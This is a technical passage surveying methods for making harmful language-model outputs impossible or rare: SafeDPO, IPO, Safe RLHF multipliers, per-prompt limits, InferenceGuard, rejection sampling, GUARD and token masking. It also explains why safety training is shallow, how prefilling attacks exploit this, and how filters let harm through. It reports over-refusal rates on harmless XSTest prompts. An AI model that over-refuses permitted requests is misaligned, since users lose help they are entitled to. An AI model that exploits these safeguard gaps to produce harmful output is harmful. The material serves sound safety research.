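DPO's set-up has the same limit. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states this set-up with full support for both the trained and reference policies. SafeDPO's target policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, so it lies outside the set of policies that DPO considers.

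A different output function could give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduces sparsemax, which finds the list of probabilities nearest to the list of scores. For scores of 2, 0 and −5, sparsemax gives the first token all the probability and the others none. *Sparse Text Generation* uses functions of this kind in language models and learns from data how many tokens to drop, meaning how many get zero probability. But these functions drop tokens because their scores are low, so a harmful response becomes impossible only if at least one of its tokens scores low enough to be dropped at its position in the response.

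Even if the network could represent a probability of zero, training would not reach it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the slope of the DPO loss with respect to g as −βσ(−βg). Its magnitude shrinks as the gap grows but is never zero at a finite gap, so each update widens the gap and makes the next update smaller. If training adjusted g directly at a constant learning rate, the implied reward gap would eventually grow only as the logarithm of the number of updates, so ten times as many updates would add about 2.3 to it. At β = 0.1, that would divide the unsafe response's odds by another ten billion, but reaching zero would take infinitely many updates. In the SafeDPO experiments, the learning rate also declined during training, which stopped after three passes through the data.

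The labels also cover very few of the possible responses. About 27,000 pairs contain about 54,000 responses, whereas a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. The theorem concerns the exact distribution of preferences over all responses. A model trained on a sample has to generalize to the rest, and the theorem does not show that it will do so correctly.

The loss for a pair also depends only on the relative likelihood of its two responses, so it can improve while both become less likely. Suppose the winner falls from 10% to 1% and the loser from 10% to 0.0001%. The loss falls by about half at β = 0.1, but the share of all other responses rises from 80% to 99%, and some of those may be harmful. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that preferred responses became much less likely when they trained Gemma-2 with DPO and with SafeDPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026)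 also notes that DPO's implied reward is poorly calibrated for responses that are rare under the reference model. Most of the harmful responses that a developer wants to remove completely are rare in this sense.

### Tokens that the penalty does not reach

The effect of the harm penalty also varies within a response. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, calculates how an objective with a harm penalty and a KL penalty changes the model at each token. The gradient of expected harm at a given position is the covariance between the expected harm of the finished response once the model has chosen that token and the direction in which the parameters would move to make the token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the harm penalty has no effect at that position.

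If the first five tokens settle whether a response is harmful, the penalty changes only those five positions, and the model continues from there as the reference model would. Young calls the point where harm is settled the harm horizon. The lack of change after that point would explain earlier observations that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. It would also explain why prefilling attacks work, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful response and lets the model continue.

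The exact solution behaves the same way. After an opening from which every continuation is harmful, all the continuations have the same penalty, so it cancels when their probabilities are normalized. Raising C makes the opening rarer but doesn't change what follows it. With an infinite penalty, the opening has probability zero and the formula leaves the probabilities of its continuations undefined. An attacker who supplies the opening therefore puts the model in a situation the guarantee doesn't cover.

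In practice, later tokens often still affect how harmful a response is, so the gradient at those tokens is usually small rather than zero. Young shows that the size of the gradient at a token is at most proportional to the square root of how much that token reduces uncertainty about harm. The analysis also treats harm as known exactly and considers one prompt at a time.

Young proposes a second penalty for failing to recover after a harmful opening. Past the harm horizon, a penalty that is the same at every position adds its weight μ to the log-odds of a recovery token such as "Sorry". If the reference model would recover 0.1% of the time, μ = 10 raises this to 95.7%. The solution is another exponential tilting, so the model still sometimes fails to recover at any finite μ.

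### Rounding to zero

A softmax probability can round to zero on a computer, which stores numbers with limited precision, although it is always positive in exact arithmetic. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If a token's logit is more than roughly 103 below the highest one, the exponential of the difference is smaller than this and rounds to zero. In the 16-bit format float16, a gap of about 17 is enough. A trained model can therefore give some tokens a computed probability of exactly zero.

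Rounding to zero is a poor basis for a guarantee because it depends on settings unrelated to harm. Many systems divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax to control how varied the output is. At a temperature of 2, a gap of 104 becomes 52, and the token's probability returns to around 10⁻²³. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gap would have to exceed about 744 for the probability to round to zero. Rounding also removes only the lowest-scoring tokens, and every token of a harmful response may score well above the cutoff.

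Rounding can make a possible response look impossible. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. A program that multiplies the token probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic will return zero. The sampler can still produce the response because it draws one token at a time. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this error.

### Preferences without disagreement

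Ordinary DPO can produce the same infinite reward gap that SafeDPO creates by design. If a fraction p of raters prefer one response to another, the gap that best fits their choices is log[p/(1 − p)]. This is 2.2 for p = 0.9, 4.6 for p = 0.99, and infinite for p = 1. When a dataset contains only one judgment of each pair, every observed fraction is either 0 or 1. The gap that minimizes the loss is then infinite for every pair, even if a second rater would have disagreed.

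When the preference probability p is 1, the penalty strength β no longer matters. At β = 0.1, a true preference of 90% should multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. With p = 1 the factor is infinite at every β, so the loss pushes the losing response's probability toward zero as if there were no KL penalty. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that safety training with DPO still overfits severely, although they attribute this to the model's uneven comprehension of the two responses in a pair.

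Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the infinite target with a finite one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives its loss for each pair as

(βg − 1/2)²

The loss is lowest at g = 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 that is 5, so training on a pair with unanimous judgments lowers the loser's odds by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, but no further. IPO is derived from an objective that rewards a response for its probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1, whereas the reward behind DPO grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. According to the survey, DPO overfit in a small synthetic experiment by IPO's inventors, while IPO did not.

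The finite target makes IPO less suitable for removing responses. Cherednichenko and Klypa compared the methods on eight models, with these ranges:

| Method | Unsafe output on malicious prompts | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | Quality on MT-Bench, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.7–53.9% | 2.7–6.7% | 3.98–4.25 |
| IPO | 9.9–38.9% | 4.2–9.8% | 3.86–4.27 |
| DPO | 1.8–18.4% | 13.6–37.4% | 3.58–4.04 |
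| SafeDPO | 0.6–8.0% | 15.6–20.1% | 1.71–4.15 |

Models trained with IPO maintained answer quality and refused few harmless prompts, but they produced far more unsafe output. SafeDPO's low rates of unsafe output are partly misleading, because some of its models had deteriorated so much that their answers were of little use.

### Wrong labels and needless refusals

An infinite penalty turns a wrong label into an absolute ban. Suppose a rater wrongly marks a correct answer about a dangerous drug interaction as unsafe. With a finite penalty of 3, the answer can still score highest if its task reward is more than 3 above the alternatives, but with an infinite penalty no lead is large enough. An infinite penalty also treats a response just over the judge's threshold the same as the worst one in the dataset.

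The opposite mistake, in which a rater marks a harmful response as safe, can be worse. If the other response in the pair is correctly marked unsafe, SafeDPO treats the harmful one as a certain winner, and training raises its implied reward relative to the other response without limit.

Caution also spreads to harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues tested this with XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Some of the safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the responses.

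| Model | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Full or partial refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO avoided 31 more harmful responses and refused 23 more harmless requests. A developer who must prevent a catastrophic response may accept that trade-off more easily than the developer of a general assistant.

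The network's shared parameters explain the refusals better than the hard constraint does, although Kim and colleagues link them to the constraint itself. The exact optimum under that constraint is defined separately for each prompt, so even an infinite penalty changes nothing on a prompt with no harmful responses. But the network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so updates that teach it to refuse a question about killing a person also affect its answer to the question about the game.

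## Using a constraint in place of a fixed weight

With a constraint, the developer chooses the tolerable amount of harm and the algorithm finds the penalty, whereas a developer who fixes a penalty C has to work out how much harm remains. Let c(x,y) measure the harm of a response, for example 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The developer can limit the average of c, the probability of harm on each prompt, or the value of c for every response.

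| Limit on | Condition | Harm it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[c(x,y)] ≤ d over all prompts and responses | Frequent harm on rare prompts |
| Each prompt | π(H\|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x | Rare harm on any prompt |
| Every response | c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every response the policy can give | None |

A limit gives a hard guarantee only if it applies to every response. Most methods for language models instead limit the average across responses, because that adds only one number to the objective.

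### The multiplier for an average limit

The problem is to maximize E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) over policies whose average cost is at most d. The standard approach subtracts the excess cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0:

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ(E[c(x,y)] − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so this is the ordinary RLHF objective with the reward r − λc. Its maximizer is another tilted distribution:

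π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

The multiplier does the job of the penalty C. At any finite λ, every response in the reference support keeps a positive probability.

To find λ, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, put π_λ back into the objective, which leaves a function of λ alone:

g(λ) = β E[log Z_λ(x)] + λd

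The slope of g is d minus the average cost of π_λ, so g is lowest where the average cost equals the limit. As λ rises, the slope changes at a rate equal to the variance of the cost on each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the average cost, and the developer can find λ by bisection. If the policy already meets the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

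In the 1% example with β = 0.1 and a limit of 0.1%, a search between 0 and 1 goes as follows.

| λ tried | Probability of harm | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007% | Lower |
| 0.25 | 0.083% | Lower |
| 0.125 | 0.289% | Higher |
| 0.1875 | 0.155% | Higher |
| 0.2188 | 0.113% | Higher |
| 0.2344 | 0.097% | Lower |

In this simple case, the formula for the penalty C gives the exact value, about 0.23, without a search. The multiplier is also the rate at which the objective improves as the limit is raised. Doubling the limit to 0.2% would improve the objective by about 0.0002.

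A search for λ needs an upper bound, and Latham and Moharrami show how to calculate one. If some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), then λ is at most the amount by which that policy's objective falls short of the unconstrained maximum, divided by the difference between the limit and the policy's cost. In the 1% example, a policy that never gives harmful responses falls short by 0.001005 and has a cost of zero, so the bound is 0.001005/d.

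| Limit d | Multiplier | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.46 | 10 |
| One in a million | 0.92 | 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 1.61 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

The bound is very loose at small limits, but this hardly matters, since twenty halvings reduce a range of a million to about 1.

At a limit of zero, Slater's condition fails because no policy has a cost below zero. The constrained problem still has a solution, the hard-constrained optimum, but π_λ only approaches it as λ grows without bound, as with the penalty C.

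### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and counted a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model learned from both comparisons and safety labels, so that its output is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones.

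The paper first states the goal as a cost of at most zero for every response. It then replaces this with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily ensure that every response is safe. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Three rounds of training turned Alpaca-7B into a series of models called Beaver. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still provoked harmful responses, and added those prompts to the training set. The share of responses on the evaluation set that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model considerably more helpful than Alpaca-7B.

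For comparison, the team trained with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of at most 0.5 or at least 5 improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted multiplier. In the exact solution, however, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier gives the same policy. The advantage must therefore come from finding a better weight or from the way training proceeds. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because the team tested no fixed weights between 2 and 5. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

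Limiting the average cost to zero still allows harmful responses, because safe responses have negative costs that offset them. If every safe response cost −1 and every harmful one cost 1, a policy that was harmful half the time would meet the limit. Dai and colleagues can tighten the limit by requiring a negative average, but the cost model that enforces it is unreliable. The version trained on data from all three rounds wrongly labeled about one response in seven as safe or harmful.

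Safe RLHF also does not establish how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the model meets the limit, which holds with a chosen probability but still concerns the average cost.

### Finding the multiplier from fixed data

Latham and Moharrami study the case where the developer has a set of comparisons and cannot collect more. Their constraint sets a minimum for the average of a second reward, which is equivalent to setting a maximum for a cost. They estimate both rewards from the comparisons, along with a bound e on the error in the second. They calculate the tilted policy exactly for each λ, so they only need to search over the single number λ.

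The simpler algorithm starts at λ = 0 and raises λ in proportion to the remaining shortfall. After T steps, the violation of the true constraint is at most e plus a term proportional to 1/(T + 1). Running more steps shrinks that term, but reducing e requires more data.

The conservative version adds e to the required minimum and then uses bisection. It returns the policy at the upper end of the final range, which is known to meet the raised minimum. If the error bound holds, that policy also meets the original minimum. If the algorithm cannot find a policy that exceeds the raised minimum, it stops without returning one.

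Latham and Moharrami say that this guarantee covers an average over a known distribution of prompts. It does not cover every individual prompt or response, or prompts from a different source. The theory also needs rewards that are linear in known features and exact averages over all responses, which nobody can compute for free-form text.

Their experiment avoids the second difficulty by allowing only two candidate responses per prompt. They took about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The policy maximized estimated safety under the constraint that it achieve 70% of the available gain in estimated helpfulness. The average shortfall fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on about 7,000 test comparisons, while the estimated safety score improved from −1.90 to −1.60. These scores come from the fitted rewards,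 and the run used a step-size rule that the theorems do not cover. The experiment is therefore evidence that the search works, but not that the responses are safe.

Chittepu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They sample responses to a small set of prompts, calculate λ from those samples, and then use r − λc to choose among several complete responses to each new prompt. This λ corresponds to the solution for a limit on the average of c when it is applied to whole responses, but it is only a heuristic when applied token by token. In both cases, λ can be miscalibrated if users' prompts differ from the sampled ones.

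### What an average can hide

Suppose again that the reference model responds harmfully 99% of the time on one prompt in a thousand and 1% of the time on the rest. Let all rewards be equal and β = 0.1. Limiting the average rate of harmful responses to 0.1% gives λ = 0.36, while limiting the rate on each prompt to 0.1% requires λ = 0.23 on the ordinary prompts and λ = 1.15 on the rare ones.

| | Harm on ordinary prompts | Harm on rare prompts | Average harm |
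|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 99% | 1.1% |
| Limit on the average | 0.027% | 73% | 0.1% |
| Limit on each prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both trained policies have the same average rate of harm, but the one trained with the average limit still responds harmfully to the rare prompts nearly three times out of four. An average limit leaves harm where removing it would produce the largest KL penalty, which is on the prompts where the reference model is worst. This reduces the total penalty only slightly, from 0.0011 with a limit on each prompt to 0.0009 with the average limit.

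Negative costs add a second problem. If one response costs −10 and another costs 5, the average is −2.5, which meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with their method reduced the number of unsafe responses.

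Peng and colleagues replace each cost c with max(c, 0), so very safe responses can't offset harmful ones in the average. The average can then be zero only if every response is safe, and they prove that their min-max problem is equivalent to constraining every response. But the equivalence depends on maximizing over λ with no upper bound. An actual run stops at a finite λ, which leaves some harm under a KL penalty.

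### Limits on individual prompts

A developer can limit the share of prompts on which the model fails, a middle option between limiting the average and limiting every prompt. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies this kind of limit to fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. It counts a safety example as a failure if fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of its safe answer by more than 0.1, and it allows at most 5% of examples to fail.

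A count of failures gives no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a ramp function. At the settings in the main experiments, each example contributes ten times the fall in its log-probability, or zero if the log-probability rose. The ramp reaches 1 at the failure threshold and keeps rising, so its average is never below the share of examples that fail. The constraint used in practice is therefore also an average, but improvements on some examples cannot offset losses on others.

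At each step, the algorithm makes the smallest change to the fine-tuning update that keeps the constraint satisfied. This guarantee requires exact gradients, so estimating them from small random batches of data can still lead to violations. Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on one Llama and two Qwen models, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier defenses.

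In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) object that a limit on the share of failures ignores how bad the failures are. They instead constrain each training example, setting a minimum probability of refusal for each unsafe prompt and a maximum for each safe one. Within those limits, training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model. Each example has its own multiplier, which rises as long as the example violates its constraint, so difficult prompts get larger weights than easy ones.

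The exact theory of multipliers works because the objective is concave in the policy's probabilities. The objective is not concave in a network's parameters, so the best multipliers need not lead to the best network. To reduce this problem, the method uses an augmented Lagrangian, which also penalizes the square of each violation. An optional version lets the algorithm loosen individual constraints for a penalty, in case some labels are wrong or some constraints conflict.

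In the safety experiment, which used a Llama-7B model, the average constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09, compared with 0.31 for an average limit and 0.32 for a fixed penalty. A cost model rated 96% of the responses harmless, compared with 53% and 78% for two average limits and 71% for a fixed penalty. On another set of unsafe prompts, the model refused every time, while its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, against 9% for other methods with the same refusal rate. The team also tested the approach on ranking documents, where a tighter average limit or a larger fixed penalty lowered the average violation but left the worst ones almost unchanged.

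This is good evidence that separate multipliers help with the worst cases. However, the constraint only sets a minimum probability of refusal, and any minimum below 100% leaves room for harmful responses. The constraint also applies only to the training prompts. The results carried over to test prompts, but Hounie and colleagues don't prove a bound on how far they will carry over.

The right limit for a single prompt also depends on how many responses a user will receive. *TRACE* (2026) applies the union bound to conversations, so the chance of at least one harmful response is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. With a limit of 0.1% per turn, the bound for a 100-turn conversation is 10%, and the actual chance is 9.5% if the turns are independent and each is at the limit. A developer who wants at most 0.1% per conversation of that length has to set the limit per turn at 0.001%.

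### A safety budget for each response

Enforcing a limit on every response requires an infinite multiplier, which a developer can approach with a growing penalty or, as SafeDPO does, by changing the training data. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses no multiplier. Its method, InferenceGuard, leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a safe response during generation.

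They treat writing as an MDP in which each new token can add to a safety cost. Every response starts with a budget, and the state includes the amount left, z:

z at the next step = (z − cost of the new token) / γ

Dividing by the discount factor γ expresses the remaining budget in the units of the next step, where a cost counts slightly less. With γ = 1 and a budget of 10, tokens with costs of 3, 4 and 2 leave z = 1, and another with a cost of 2 takes z to −1.

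In most processes, an agent can reach the same state after using different amounts of its budget, so the state has to include how much is left. In a language model, the text so far already determines the remaining budget, but tracking it saves the algorithm from inferring it.

The next step is to make the task cost infinite whenever z is zero or less. If safety costs are never negative, z cannot become positive again once the budget is spent, so keeping z above zero throughout is the same as staying within the budget overall. The constrained problem is now an ordinary one in which the agent minimizes its expected task cost.

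By the almost-sure theorem, any optimal policy for this problem with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one. This is because the expected cost would be infinite if any response over budget had a positive probability. With finitely many possible responses, this is a hard guarantee against whatever the cost function and the budget define as unsafe.

The theorem is consistent with support preservation, because the penalty for a violation is infinite and the objective contains no KL term. Ji and colleagues keep the text close to the original model by sampling from that model.

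In practice, a large finite number n replaces infinity, which is harmless as long as the objective has no KL penalty. Suppose task costs lie between 0 and G, γ is 0.999 (as in the experiments), and responses have at most 128 tokens. A violation then has a cost of at least 0.88n, because 0.999¹²⁸ is about 0.88. If any response within the budget exists, an n above 1.14G makes every violation worse than that response. A finite ethical weight is sufficient in a finite MDP for the same reason.

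### How InferenceGuard searches

InferenceGuard cannot solve the problem exactly, so it uses a learned critic and a beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel. The critic is a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the language model's internal state and the remaining budget as input. Its two outputs estimate whether the response will finish within budget and what its final task cost will be. Its training data were five responses per prompt from the unmodified model.

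The search works in blocks of 32 tokens. In the main setting, it draws 128 continuations, scores them and keeps the best 32. A continuation gets the penalty n if it has exceeded the budget or if the critic estimates its chance of finishing within budget at 0.5 or less. If no continuation passes, the algorithm tries once more, avoiding tokens already used at the same positions. After the second round, it continues with the best candidates, even if all of them failed.

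Ji and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with a budget of 10. They compared it with simpler searches, some of which used a fixed multiplier of 5 instead of a budget.

| Method | Alpaca-7B, within budget | Alpaca-7B, average cost | Beaver-7B-v3, within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.47% | 1.33 | 75.89% |
| Beam search with a multiplier | 52.43% | −1.28 | 87.35% |
| Beam search with a budget | 61.79% | 0.55 | 97.36% |
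| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | −0.63 | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | −1.01 | 100% |

On Alpaca-7B, beam search with a multiplier had the lowest average cost in the table, yet almost half its responses went over budget. A multiplier rewards making safe responses even safer, whereas a budget does not. The comparison would be fairer with a multiplier adjusted to meet a limit, as in Safe RLHF. InferenceGuard is also slow. With the critic, it took 71 seconds per response on Alpaca-7B, compared with 1.1 seconds for the model alone.

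### Why 91% is compatible with the theorem

The theorem describes an optimal policy, which a limited search does not always find. If only 1% of the continuations of a difficult prompt are safe, two rounds of 128 independent draws would miss all of them about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁶). If only 0.1% are safe, the draws would miss them all 77% of the time. This probably explains much of the difference between the two models, since Beaver-7B-v3 had already been through Safe RLHF and generates safe continuations much more often.

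The theorem also assumes exact values where InferenceGuard uses the critic's estimates. The critic was trained to predict what happens when the unmodified model finishes a response, but the search finishes it differently. With a cutoff of 0.5, the search can accept a continuation whose estimated probability of going over budget is almost 50%.

Even the 100% on Beaver-7B-v3 comes from one test set and is measured by the same cost model that guides the search, so harmful text that the cost model misses can pass both the search and the evaluation. A budget of 10 also allows a response to accumulate some cost and still count as safe. The proof assumes nonnegative costs, but Safe RLHF's cost model is designed to give safe text negative costs. Unless the implementation removes those negative values, a harmless opening could increase the budget for a harmful ending, which would bring back safety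 compensation within a single response. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

The rule for the last round is enough to break the guarantee. *CARE* (2025), which also checks and rewrites text during decoding, has the same rule and acknowledges that a harmful response may still get through, because generation continues when the retries run out. A developer can close this gap by returning a fixed refusal whenever the search fails, but any guarantee then depends on the check used to approve a finished response.

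## Filtering harmful responses

A filter checks each finished response before the user sees it. If the filter blocks every harmful response and the system releases only responses that pass, the probability of releasing a harmful response is exactly zero. This holds even if the model gives every response a positive probability, because the guarantee applies to the whole system, not the model alone.

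### Drawing until a response passes

Rejection sampling draws responses repeatedly and releases the first one that passes the check. Let A be the acceptance rate, the probability that a single draw passes. The system releases a safe response y on draw k if the first k − 1 draws fail and the next one is y. This has probability (1 − A)^(k−1) π*(y), and adding up over all k gives

π*(y) × [1 + (1 − A) + (1 − A)² + …] = π*(y) / A

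For the tilted model with a perfect check, A is Z_safe/Z, so Z cancels:

π*(y) / A = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_safe

This is exactly the hard-constrained optimum, which the tilted model alone only approaches as the penalty C grows without bound.

The size of C does not affect the result. In the earlier example without a penalty, the tilted model refuses 34.6% of the time, gives a useful answer 61.1% of the time and a harmful one 4.3% of the time. Discarding the harmful answers and rescaling gives 36.1% refusals and 63.9% useful answers, the same percentages an infinite penalty would produce.

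A penalty makes the filter faster. The expected number of draws is 1/A, which is 1.04 in this example but 100 for a prompt where 99% of the model's responses are harmful. If a penalty of C = 1 has reduced that 99% to 0.45%, the expected number falls to about 1.005.

### When nothing passes

The number of draws has no upper limit, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out. At an acceptance rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 draws all fail, and it takes 459 draws to reach a 99% chance of at least one success. If the model cannot produce a safe response to the prompt, the loop never ends.

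A deployed system therefore needs a maximum number of draws, N, and something to send when all of them fail. The safe choice is a fixed refusal that people have approved in advance, which keeps the guarantee for any N, even N = 1. Sending the least bad rejected response instead would break the guarantee, as it does in InferenceGuard. With the fixed refusal, the output differs from the hard-constrained optimum by a total variation distance of at most (1 − A)^N. If A is 99%, ten draws reduce this bound to 10⁻²⁰. If A is 1%, the system still sends the refusal 90% of the time after ten draws, so it is safe but not very useful on that prompt.

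### GUARD

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study how to enforce strict rules with rejection sampling and propose a faster version called GUARD. They start with a language model a and a check b(y), which is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails, and aim for the ideal filtered distribution

g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Σ_y a(y) b(y)

If a is the tilted model and b is a perfect check for harm, then g is the hard-constrained optimum. Of all distributions that give harmful responses zero probability, g has the smallest KL divergence from a. It also preserves the relative probabilities that a assigns to the responses that pass the check.

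Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, a developer cannot always train a new model that produces g directly and needs no filter. P ≠ NP is the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Under that assumption, there is an efficient model a and an efficient check b whose ideal distribution cannot be matched by any efficient autoregressive model, which is one that writes a response token by token.

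The proof uses 3SAT, a type of puzzle in which the solver sets variables to 0 or 1 so that every clause in a list is true. The model a writes a puzzle followed by a proposed answer, for example:

x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ; ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 # 1 1 0

The two clauses mean "x1 or not x2 or x3" and "not x1 or not x3", and the answer 1 1 0 satisfies both. The check accepts a string only if the answer solves the puzzle, which is quick to verify. A puzzle can therefore appear under g only if it has a solution. If an efficient autoregressive model matched g, anyone could multiply the next-token probabilities it assigns to a puzzle and see whether the product was zero. This would show in polynomial time whether the puzzle has a solution, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

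The published definition of an autoregressive model uses an ordinary softmax. With finite logits, such a model cannot match any g that contains a zero, so the result holds without any conjecture. The 3SAT argument is needed for models that can also set some token probabilities to zero, but it does not apply to every rule. For example, if the rule only fixes the opening words, the original model can continue from them.

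Rejection sampling avoids the problem by drawing a puzzle and an answer together and checking the pair, which never requires determining whether a given puzzle has a solution. However, it may take a great many draws.

GUARD reduces the number of draws by training an approximation of g, called a′, and then filtering the output of a′. If g′ is the distribution after filtering and A′ is the acceptance rate of a′, then

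KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log A′

Neither KL(g‖g′) nor −log A′ can be negative, so training a′ to be closer to g limits both the distortion and the number of draws. For example, if KL(g‖a′) is 0.69, the acceptance rate is at least 50%.

The team tested GUARD on two rules that ordinary models rarely satisfy.

| | Required word | Happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2B | GPT-2 trained on short stories |
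| Rule | A 30-token text contains "amazing" | After a sad opening, the last sentence scores above 0.98 for positivity |
| Acceptance rate before | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| Acceptance rate with GUARD | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Average draws | 435 before, 2.4 after | 200 before, 3.3 after |

Every released text satisfied its rule by construction. In the first experiment, KL(g‖g′) was 0.63, compared with 6.06 for a sampler that forced "amazing" into the last position when it had not appeared earlier. Asking for the word in the prompt raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the texts were less varied and tended to use the word near the beginning. Starting with prompted samples and then training gave the best results.

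Neither experiment concerned harm. On most prompts a safety filter would accept nearly every response, so GUARD's training would help mainly on prompts where the model's responses are usually harmful. A harm penalty can also raise the acceptance rate, and in the exact solution it does so without changing the relative probabilities of safe responses, so KL(g‖g′) is zero.

### Training toward the filtered distribution

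In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use g as a training target for mathematical proofs, with the proof checker Lean determining which proofs are correct. They prove that if correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the tilted solution approaches g as β approaches zero.

A model trained toward g still needs a filter. Suppose it matches g's relative probabilities among the responses that pass, but breaks the rule with probability ε. The forward divergence KL(g‖π) is then −log(1 − ε), or roughly ε, so a model that fails once in a million responses has a divergence of only about one millionth. The reverse divergence KL(π‖g) is infinite if the model breaks the rule at all, but a model trained with it tends to concentrate on a few correct answers and lose the others.

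The method from Kruszewski and colleagues can use either divergence or a compromise between them. On 200 test theorems, settings near the reverse divergence did best with a single attempt, and settings closer to the forward divergence solved the most theorems within 256 attempts. They acknowledge that the added variety comes with weaker adherence to the check. They consider this harmless for theorem proving but more worrying for alignment, and mention GUARD as a possible remedy.

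### Masking tokens

Token masking enforces a rule during generation. At each step, the sampler sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. This avoids discarding whole responses, but it changes the relative probabilities of the responses that remain.

Suppose the rule bans the word "malaria", and half of a model's responses open with a sentence about mosquitoes. Of these, 90% continue with "malaria" and 10% with "illness". The other half of the responses are about wheat and never mention malaria.

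| Response | Model | Rejection sampling | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes, then "malaria" | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Mosquitoes, then "illness" | 5% | 9.1% | 50% |
| Wheat | 50% | 90.9% | 50% |

Both methods enforce the rule. Rejection sampling makes the mosquito opening rarer because that opening usually leads to the banned word. Masking leaves the opening as common as before and forces a different ending, so "illness" becomes ten times as common as in the original model. If the banned word stands for something harmful, the model under masking still reaches the point where it would have done harm, and the replacement may be a paraphrase. Masking one token may also fail to ban the word, since Gemma's tokenizer, for example, can represent "amazing" as a single token or as "ama" followed by "zing".

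Masking can also lead to dead ends. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model that has written "a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not yet broken the rule but has no good way to continue.

Their method speeds up masking and corrects the distortion. Masking may have to test more than 100,000 tokens at each step. The new method draws one token from the model and tests only that one. If the token fails, the method excludes it and draws again. This gives the same distribution as masking, usually after two or three tests.

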